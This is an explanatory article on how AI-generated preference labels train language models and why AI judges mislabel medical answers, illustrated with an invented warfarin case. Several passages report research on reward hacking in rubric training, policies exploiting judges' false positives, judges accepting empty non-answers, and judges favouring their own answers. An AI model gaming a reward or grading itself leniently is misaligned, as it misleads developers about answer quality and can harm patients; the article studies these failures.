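# How reliable are AI-generated preference labels in medicine and other fields that demand accuracy?

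## How AI feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one language model using another model's judgements of its answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. A second model, the judge, compares or grades those answers, and training makes the policy more likely to write answers like the ones the judge preferred. The standard form of RLAIF adds a third model, the reward model, which developers train on the judge's comparisons to give any answer a single score. They then train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

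RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the comparing. RLHF collects comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. RLHF uses tens of thousands of these labels.

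AI preference labels can cost much less than human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of one label, at 2023 prices, for a short text with two candidate summaries. It was about $0.67 through Google Cloud's human annotation service and about $0.06 with OpenAI's GPT-4, which read every pair twice. The estimate covers ordinary annotators and excludes their training and the higher pay of experts, so the gap is presumably a good deal wider for physicians. AI is also used where human-written material is scarce. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found few human-written sets of grading criteria for medical and scientific questions, so they had language models generate them.

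Medicine needs separate treatment because the saving from AI labels carries a risk there. A rater can compare two summaries of a post using only the text on the screen, but comparing two answers about a drug requires facts that appear in neither answer. A rater without those facts will still pick one. Lee and colleagues otherwise recommend AI labels, but they urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they hold that trained human experts should remain the gold standard.

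### Where the method came from

The name dates from December 2022, when the AI company Anthropic published a method for making a chatbot less harmful without human labels on harm. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution" of the title. For each comparison, they gave the judge a conversation, two possible replies and a multiple-choice question based on one randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the judge picks the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge produced 182,831 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on these and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

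The first RLAIF system combined human and AI labels, and its AI labels covered only harmlessness. Harmlessness is a favourable case for an AI judge because a one-sentence principle provides much of what the judge needs to know about good conduct, but no such principle can provide the knowledge of pharmacology needed to judge medical answers.

Lee and colleagues then compared AI labels with human labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done, and kept the rest of the procedure as similar as they could. Their judge was the large version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, and their policy was the smallest version. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels (RLAIF) to those from the starting model 71% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on human labels (RLHF) 73% of the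 time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and when evaluators compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. On harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

Some of the gain in summarisation came from length, since both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. After a statistical correction for length, their win rates fell to 59% and 61%, and AI and human labels still performed about equally well. However, the human labels came from ordinary annotators, on tasks where a careful reader can see which answer is better. The result does not show whether AI labels would match human labels on tasks where careful reading is not enough.

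### A patient on warfarin

An invented case illustrates each step. A patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has just been prescribed the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a bladder infection and asks a chatbot whether it is all right to take the two together.

Answer A is four fluent paragraphs long. It explains what each drug is for, says that the drugs act on different systems and are safe to take together, tells the patient to finish the course, and suggests mentioning any unusual bruising at the next check-up. Answer B is two sentences long. It warns that co-trimoxazole can raise the risk of serious bleeding in people taking warfarin, and it tells the patient to call the prescriber before the first dose because a different antibiotic or extra blood tests may be needed.

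Answer B is right. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, describe two probable mechanisms. Co-trimoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down, and it disturbs the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. In one study they review, patients on long-term warfarin admitted to hospital with upper-gut bleeding had 3.84 times the odds of a recent co-trimoxazole prescription. Another found about five times the rate of hospital admissions for bleeding, with a wide confidence interval (2.00 to 12.88). Vega and colleagues recommend close monitoring of the INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots, and say that a lower warfarin dose may help. Doctors do sometimes prescribe both drugs together. In *Characteristics of patients with thromboembolic disorders on warfarin therapy*, a study in a resource-limited setting,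 nine of 63 patients received both.

### From two answers to a preference label

Lee and colleagues' procedure is a good template because most later versions change only parts of it. First, the policy, or its starting version, writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. One model can produce both because language models choose each word partly at random.

The judge then receives a prompt containing instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the patient's question and the two answers, numbered 1 and 2. The prompt ends where the number of the better answer should follow. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the developer can read off the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" without generating any text. The softmax function converts these into two values that sum to one. If the log-probability is −0.2 for "1" and −2.0 for "2",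 the result is 0.86 for the first answer and 0.14 for the second.

The developer then swaps the two answers and runs the judge again to reduce the effect of position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues measured how often their judges chose the same position in both runs, and therefore a different answer each time. The largest PaLM 2 model did so for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. When the largest model did this, it almost always chose the answer it read first. Averaging the two runs cancels much of the bias and produces the soft label, which gives a probability for each answer instead of naming a single winner.

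For the warfarin pair, two judges might return these numbers:

| Judge | Probability that A is better, A shown first | Probability that A is better, B shown first | Soft label (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the interaction | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08, 0.92 |
| Does not know it | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.80, 0.20 |

Both judges slightly favour the answer shown first, and averaging over both orders corrects for that. Averaging doesn't correct the ignorant judge's main error, which is to prefer A in either position. This judge can't tell which answer is right on the point where they contradict each other, so it relies on A being fuller, friendlier and better organised.

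Developers have tried to improve the judge's labels by having it reason in writing before it gives its verdict. Lee and colleagues found that, with their short instructions, this raised agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Written reasoning also pushes soft labels close to 0 or 1, because the model puts nearly all the probability on the answer it has argued for. Bai and colleagues had already seen this effect, and they got better results by clamping such labels to between 40% and 60%, so that even a confident verdict counted as only a slight preference.

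When the judge gave no written reasoning, the researchers found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. They suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 80% probability were right about 80% of the time. They checked calibration on questions about helpfulness, honesty and harm. That check doesn't support the 0.80 in the table, which measures how strongly the judge prefers one answer because of a false belief.

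### Fitting the reward model

The judge labels only a limited set of answer pairs, but the policy will write millions of new answers. A reward model scores the answers that the judge has not labeled. Developers usually build it by replacing a pretrained language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the reward r.

To learn rewards from comparisons, one needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

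P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For a hard label, with w for the winning answer and l for the losing one, that means minimising the loss

loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l)

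averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the winner already scores well above the loser, and it grows steadily when the order is the wrong way round. With a soft label that gives A the probability p, both outcomes enter in proportion:

loss = −[ p × log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) + (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r_B − r_A) ]

This expression is smallest when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) equals p. If the warfarin pair were the only data, the knowledgeable judge's label would put B ahead by 2.44 points and the ignorant judge's would put A ahead by 1.39. In practice the model fits one set of weights to many pairs at once, so a label also shifts the scores of answers similar to those in the pair.

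Two properties of this set-up matter for accuracy. First, as Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so no score marks the line between correct and incorrect answers, and a wrong answer can score well merely by being better than another wrong one. Second, the loss does not measure whether an answer is true. The model learns whatever reward best accounts for the labels, so it will learn to score fluency if the judge's preference for fluency accounts for them better than medical correctness does.

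The standard procedure no longer uses the judge once the reward model is trained. The judge's verdicts affect later training only through the reward model's weights. Lee and colleagues describe training the reward model on these verdicts as a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another.

### Training the policy

The rest of training is a loop in which the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is widely used for this. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler and older algorithm, with a second network that estimates the expected score. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above that estimate and less likely if it scores below.

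Left to itself the loop tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on. A policy that moves far enough away will find text with a high score and little merit. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the policy writes exactly as the starting model does and grows as the two diverge. The constant β sets the price of drifting. (Lee and colleagues weight the two terms slightly differently, multiplying the reward by 1 − β, and they set β to 0.05.)

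This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and the reward model has learned the ignorant judge's label exactly, so it scores A 1.39 points above B. With β at 1, the optimal policy writes A four times as often as B, and with β at 0.5, sixteen times as often. If the reward model has instead learned the knowledgeable judge's label, the optimal policy favours B by about 11.5 to one with β at 1 and about 132 to one with β at 0.5.

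Real training stops short of this optimum, but the formula shows that the penalty limits how far the policy moves and restrains corrections as strongly as new mistakes.

### Direct scoring by the judge

Lee and colleagues also tried direct RLAIF, which leaves out the reward model. The judge instead rates each answer from 1 to 10 as the policy produces it. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the token probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that assigns 20% to a rating of 7, 50% to 8 and 30% to 9 gives a score of 8.1. The developers then rescale the scores to between −1 and 1.

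In direct scoring, the judge's verdict serves as the reward at every step of training. This addresses a criticism of the standard pipeline, where the reward model learns from the starting policy's answers and becomes outdated as the policy changes. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge in both cases, evaluators preferred the directly scored policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. When evaluators compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the directly scored one 60% of the time, or 56% after correction for length.

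This method requires the judge to run on every answer throughout training, whereas the standard pipeline needs it only once for each labelled pair. That encourages using a small judge, and small models know less. In the helpful-dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Evaluators still preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time, a gain in helpfulness. For the warfarin question, however, such a judge would have the same gaps in its knowledge of pharmacology as the model that wrote the answers.

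### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model by algebra. If the best policy follows from the reward by a known formula, one can turn the formula round and express the reward through the policy. It comes out as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula only differences count, so that extra term cancels. What is left is a loss in the policy alone:

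loss = −log sigmoid( β × log[π(w) / π_start(w)] − β × log[π(l) / π_start(l)] )

Here π(w) is the probability that the policy gives to the winning answer for that prompt, and π_start(w) is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer. Training goes through the stored pairs and, for each one, raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. It doesn't require new answers or reinforcement learning.

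Rafailov and colleagues developed the method on human preferences, but the formula is the same whatever the source of the labels. If an AI judge supplies them, its verdict determines which answer is w in the policy's loss, without a separate reward model in between. The more the policy's current ranking of the pair conflicts with the label, the larger the update. The ignorant judge's label therefore pushes a policy toward Answer A more strongly if the policy has already moved toward Answer B than if it has moved toward A.

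### Rubric rewards and group-relative training

In the variant most relevant to current medical work, the judge goes through a checklist instead of giving an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning has succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Most clinical questions have no such automatic check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics, lists of explicit criteria for a good answer, as a way to extend this kind of training to areas without an automatic check and to add detail to the reward in areas that have one.

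Gunjal and colleagues give each prompt its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each with a weight. The judge decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights)

They used four grades of importance. Essential criteria carry a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe a mistake the answer should avoid, carry 0.9. A short rubric for the warfarin question might look like this, with the verdicts of a judge that reads carefully:

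| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Tells the patient to contact the prescriber before the first dose | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Avoids calling the combination safe | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Explains what each drug is for | 0.3 | yes | no |

Answer A earns 0.3 of 2.9 points, a reward of 0.10, and Answer B earns 2.6 of 2.9, or 0.90. In a variant of this formula, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights for undesirable features and credit an answer for avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a method in which the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

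With a rubric, the judge can rely on the criteria for pharmacology instead of its own knowledge. To tick the first row, it must recognise a warning about bleeding, but it need not know whether the warning is true. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, another language model wrote the criteria from reference answers (answers believed to be correct). The scores therefore depend on a model's judgement both when the rubric is drafted and when each answer is checked against each criterion.

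Training on these rewards usually relies on group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains it as comparing several answers to a single question. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Each answer then receives an advantage, which says how strongly training should encourage or discourage it:

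advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

PPO needs an extra network to estimate the expected score, while this method uses the group average instead. It keeps the penalty for drifting from the starting model and includes it in the loss.

Suppose one answer in a group of four resembles B and the other three resemble A. With rewards of 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the good answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training strongly favors giving the warning. Now suppose the judge mistakes a remark about unusual bruising in one of the three reassuring answers for a warning about bleeding, and marks the first criterion as met. That answer's reward rises to 0.45, and the advantages become 1.56, 0.19, −0.87 and −0.87. The miscredited answer has only half the reward of the correct one, but its advantage is positive because its reward is above the group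 average. Training therefore makes an answer that calls the combination safe somewhat more likely.

Such slips are partly due to budget. A run that scores 16 answers to each of thousands of prompts on a dozen criteria requires an enormous number of verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model, as their judge. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the stronger of their two judges cost substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which they say is partly why weak judges remain common in rubric training.

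### How much a better judge changes the policy

Lee and colleagues ran one direct test of whether modest differences in judging affect the trained policy. They had the same judge label a summarisation task with two different prompts. The short prompt asked only which summary was better. The detailed one defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had the judge reason in writing before choosing. Labels from the short prompt agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time, and labels from the detailed prompt 78.0%. The researchers then trained a policy on each set of labels. Human evaluators preferred the summaries from the policy trained on the detailed-prompt labels 59% of the time.

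A difference of about two labels in a hundred therefore coincided with a visible difference in the trained model. However, the 59% falls to 55% after correction for length, and it comes from a single pair of policies, which Lee and colleagues call too little for a general conclusion. The two prompts may also have changed which pairs the judge got wrong as well as how many, and an agreement rate cannot show that. For example, a judge could fail on every drug interaction in a large medical set and lose only a point or two of agreement.

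In the same experiment, the reward model trained on short-prompt labels agreed with a separate set of human preferences 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on detailed-prompt labels. Yet the policy trained with the detailed-prompt reward model ranked higher. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how useful it is, and that the dependable test is to train the policy and have people evaluate its output.

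## Why an AI judge mislabels medical answers

The judge that preferred Answer A in the warfarin example lacked the information that co-trimoxazole raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. A missing fact is the simplest cause of a wrong medical label and the one researchers have tested most directly. But a judge with that information can still choose A. It may rely on an outdated guideline, reason incorrectly, overlook an omission, or overrate a long, confident answer.

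### Questions the judge cannot answer

If missing facts cause wrong labels, a judge should do worst on the questions it would get wrong itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this in finance, where an answer can also read well and be wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. A typical question is how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts under an international accounting standard. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test with reference answers by GPT-4, and corrected the 15 reference answers that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

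Six models, all released in 2024, answered the 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and for the finance questions these were the same professionals. They marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the six models then served as judges. In the pairwise task, a judge received one correct and one incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It received each pair in both orders, and a change of choice counted as a tie.

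Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. Because the experts had also graded the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions that each judge had answered correctly from those it had not. These are the kappas for the pairwise task:

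| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the experts on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. With a correct answer in the prompt, the same judges graded the same responses far better, as the last column shows. Their poor grading was therefore mostly due to not having the answer, rather than to the questions being harder for anyone to grade.

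A correct reference could also make up for a judge's smaller size. When judges graded one response at a time, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it could not. GPT-4o without references reached 0.46 and 0.16. These figures are not perfectly comparable because the two judges failed on different questions, but Krumdick and colleagues confirm the advantage on the same set of responses.

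GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the finance questions correctly, and its verdicts were poor on the rest, almost a third of the total. A 2026 model would presumably get fewer questions wrong, but that is no reason to expect better verdicts on the ones it still gets wrong.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models from that year (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B-v2.6) on the legal qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded the exam, its results differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This is consistent with the finance result, but an overall difference can't show whether the grader failed on the questions it didn't know.

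### When checking is easier than answering

Checking an answer can take much less ability than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number requires a long search, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. The same is true in parts of medicine. If an answer says that a 20 kg child needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, and therefore 3,000 mg, the judge can multiply and get 300 mg. If the judge has the drug's leaflet in its prompt, it only has to find the relevant line and compare it with the answer.

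The objection fails for the warfarin question when the judge has no source to consult. The claim that two drugs are safe together has no steps to check, so the judge can only compare it with what it learned in training. Even in the paracetamol example, checking the multiplication does not show whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right dose. Reading Answer B may still help a little, because a model that would not have mentioned the bleeding risk unprompted may recognise it as true. The kappas of 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama are consistent with some help of this kind.

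In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested when AI models can judge answers correctly. They had 15 models, released between 2024 and spring 2025, answer questions and judge one another's answers without an answer key. The questions were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model tried every problem 64 times, and the researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate.

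As problems grew harder, judges accepted fewer correct answers, while their rate of catching wrong answers followed no clear trend. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation in the judges' written reasoning. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the answer they were given.

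How often the judge caught wrong answers depended on the strength of the model that wrote them. As judge, Qwen2.5-72B (2024) caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B (2024) but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B (2025). Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips. A strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a sound solution. This is a problem for training, which is meant to make the policy stronger while the judge stays the same. However, the figures compare different models, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy produces exploitable false positives as it changes during training.

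Zhou and colleagues found that a more capable judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. On medium problems, this score rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems it levelled off at about 0.65. On hard knowledge questions, the closest match in this work to a question about a rare drug interaction, it barely changed with the judge's ability. These problems were hard for models of 2024 and early 2025, so a newer judge may well do better on them.

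### Outdated guidelines

A judge may have learned a rule that is now out of date. Suppose a clinic once let warfarin patients start co-trimoxazole and have their blood tested at the next routine visit, but now asks them to phone before the first dose. A judge that learned the old rule may mark Answer B down as needlessly alarming, even if it has also learned that the drugs interact. A judge with the old guideline in its prompt may be even more likely to do so.

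To test the effect of wrong references, Krumdick and colleagues edited the human answers to reach a false conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall agreement with the experts fell to a kappa of 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference. A reference taken at random from another question did not lower agreement (0.50). The judges evidently detected irrelevant references but often followed relevant ones that were false. In a few cases, a judge rejected the false reference and graded the response correctly.

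When a judge's reference is wrong or incomplete, most of its errors are rejections of good answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions and a 2026 judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Among 624 answers, a judge that saw only the reference list wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete. In a separate sample, they estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct, because its labels record agreement with the references. One correct answer scored zero because the references were out of date. A medical judge with outdated references would likewise penalise the model being trained for giving up-to-date answers.

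### Invented reasons for a verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before they choose, and that reasoning can contain a hallucination. For the warfarin pair, a judge might write that the two drugs cannot affect each other because the body clears them by separate routes. The claim about separate routes is false, since co-trimoxazole inhibits the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, but the verdict for A follows logically from it. Written reasoning also pushes soft labels towards 0 or 1, so a hallucinated reason can make a wrong label more extreme.

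Zhou and colleagues examined cases where AI judges had rejected a correct answer, looking for mistakes in the judge's own attempt at a solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of these rejections contained such a mistake. The researchers used a language model to find the mistakes, so the figure is itself an AI judge's estimate.

Krumdick and colleagues had each judge write its own answer first and then use it as the reference. In the pairwise task, this raised agreement for all five judges on questions they could answer. It raised agreement for none of them on questions they could not answer, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. A judge that writes a wrong answer then compares the responses with its own mistake. In some verdicts, judges that had a reference also claimed that a response agreed with it when it did not.

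### Omissions and missing patient details

Answer A contains a false statement that a judge could find. Without the claims that the drugs act on different systems and are safe together, the answer would only explain what each drug does, advise finishing the course and suggest mentioning unusual bruising. A judge could check this version line by line without finding a plain falsehood. The answer would still be dangerous because it omits the warning about bleeding, and the judge would have to think of that warning itself to notice the omission. The case studies of Zhou and colleagues include errors of this type in mathematics, where a strong model missed one of the cases it had to consider and built a tidy solution on the rest. Judges tended to accept these solutions.

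The question also leaves out information a judge needs. The patient has not said whether the prescriber knew about the warfarin, what the last blood test showed, how well their kidneys work or what else they take. If the prescriber has already lowered the warfarin dose and booked a test, Answer B's phone call is harmless but unnecessary. If the patient already has black stools, a phone call before the first dose is too weak a response. A physician would ask for these details, but a judge comparing two finished answers usually has to choose based on an unstated assumption about the patient. Greater medical knowledge would reduce most of the other errors described here, but it would not supply the missing details.

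### Length, confidence and familiar wording

Presentation can determine an AI judge's label when content does not. Researchers have repeatedly found that the length, order and tone of answers sway AI judges, as Krumdick and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Answer A is wrong, but it is longer, states its conclusion without hedging, and gives familiar advice of the kind found in many leaflets, "finish the course". Answer B is brief and says only that other measures "may be needed", which is medically appropriate but sounds less sure.

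Developers often try to correct for this in the judge's instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a prompt that instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Longer answers tend to have more depth and detail, so rewarding those qualities partly restores the preference for length. Accuracy is only one of the six factors, so a judge that follows these instructions could prefer Answer A even if it rated its central claim as doubtful.

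An AI judge can accept an answer that has no content. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced answers with single symbols or stock phrases that usually open a chain of reasoning. Among four models from 2024, Llama-3-70B accepted these non-answers as correct 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. The better models made this mistake much less often, but size alone did not reliably prevent it. In another experiment in the survey, a policy was trained on scores from models that rate individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that this share depended on wording.

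### Gaps that judge and policy share

A judge with gaps in its knowledge could still correct the policy if the policy had different gaps. For example, a judge that knows about co-trimoxazole would correct a policy that doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how much models' gaps differ.

Comparing two models' mistakes requires an allowance for chance, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they in fact match on 95%, the excess is

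similarity = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.72

Goel and colleagues refined this older measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only the model's first choice. Zero still means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

In one study, nine AI judges, all released in 2024, marked free-text answers by 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this reflects ability, since good models resemble one another by being right. Corrected for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family,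 to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

For the warfarin pair, a judge is therefore most likely to pass Answer A when it would have written something similar. The extreme case is a judge that is the same model as the policy, as in the helpful-dialogue experiment of Lee and colleagues. Choosing a judge from another company only partly solves this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes grew more alike as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. They don't establish why, but developers draw on much of the same public text, and a drug interaction that this text rarely mentions will probably be unfamiliar to all their models. Gupta and Joshi found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel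 was equivalent to about two independent votes.

The similarity results are correlations from questions with known answers, and nobody has yet made a judge less like a policy while holding the judge's ability fixed. However, Goel and colleagues trained 7–9-billion-parameter models on labels from 1–3-billion-parameter models in 15 language tasks, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. This was supervised training on labels, without a reward model, but it suggests that a judge helps a policy more when the two have learned different things.

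A judge's leniency towards its own answers is a special case. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, especially when they had no reference answer or used one they had written themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Ten physicians and nine AI judges, which ran in February and March 2026, graded 19,000 short answers to German medical exam questions. Four of five judges passed their own answers more often than judges from other model families passed the same answers on average, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons within a model family, such as one Gemini model grading another, the judge was also more lenient than judges from other families,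 by 4 to 12 points.

Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were exceptions. Qwen3-4B graded its own answers more harshly than outside judges did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the same with answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method cannot fully separate favouritism from general leniency, because a judge that passes more of every model's answers would also show a positive difference. Either one would give the policy credit for wrong answers.

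### Detecting medical hallucinations

The finance and maths results suggest that medical judges should be least reliable on false answers that are close to the truth. *MedHallu* (2025) tests this with 10,000 medical question-and-answer pairs. Each entry has a question, a true answer and a plausible false answer generated by a language model, and the model under test has to tell true from false. Models available by early 2025 had significant limitations, especially with false answers closest in content to the true one. By that measure, Answer A is fairly easy to judge because it flatly contradicts the facts. A harder case would be an answer that correctly warns about bleeding but then wrongly says that a normal blood test last month rules out the danger.

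Including relevant knowledge in the prompt improved hallucination detection, and general-purpose models could then outperform models with special medical training. Similarly, in the finance experiment, a correct reference mattered more than the size of the judge. Letting models answer "not sure" also raised precision, the share of their hallucination warnings that were justified.

Later test suites, including *Medmarks* (2026), have adopted the benchmark. *Medmarks* scores models by precision and by F1, which combines precision with the share of all hallucinations that the model catches. It also records how much F1 changes when the model receives relevant knowledge, which helps anyone choosing a judge distinguish a model that lacks the facts from one that can't apply them.

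The German study gives the closest comparable evidence for 2026 models, since its judges also had to recognise medical answers that sound right but are wrong. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.694. A single physician compared with the other nine reached 0.709 on average. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616 and the small Gemma 3 4B only 0.327. These results look much better than those of the older models, but the task was easier in two respects. Most answers were one word or a short term, so the judges seldom had to find a false clause in an otherwise correct paragraph. They also saw the original reference answer, which a judge in ordinary RLAIF does not.

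### Whether judges abstain

Philipp and colleagues told everyone in the study to abstain when they lacked the expertise for a confident judgement. The physicians abstained more often as questions became harder, with their median abstention rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest.

| Rater | Abstained on easiest questions | Abstained on hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
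| Physicians (median) | 2.68% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% |

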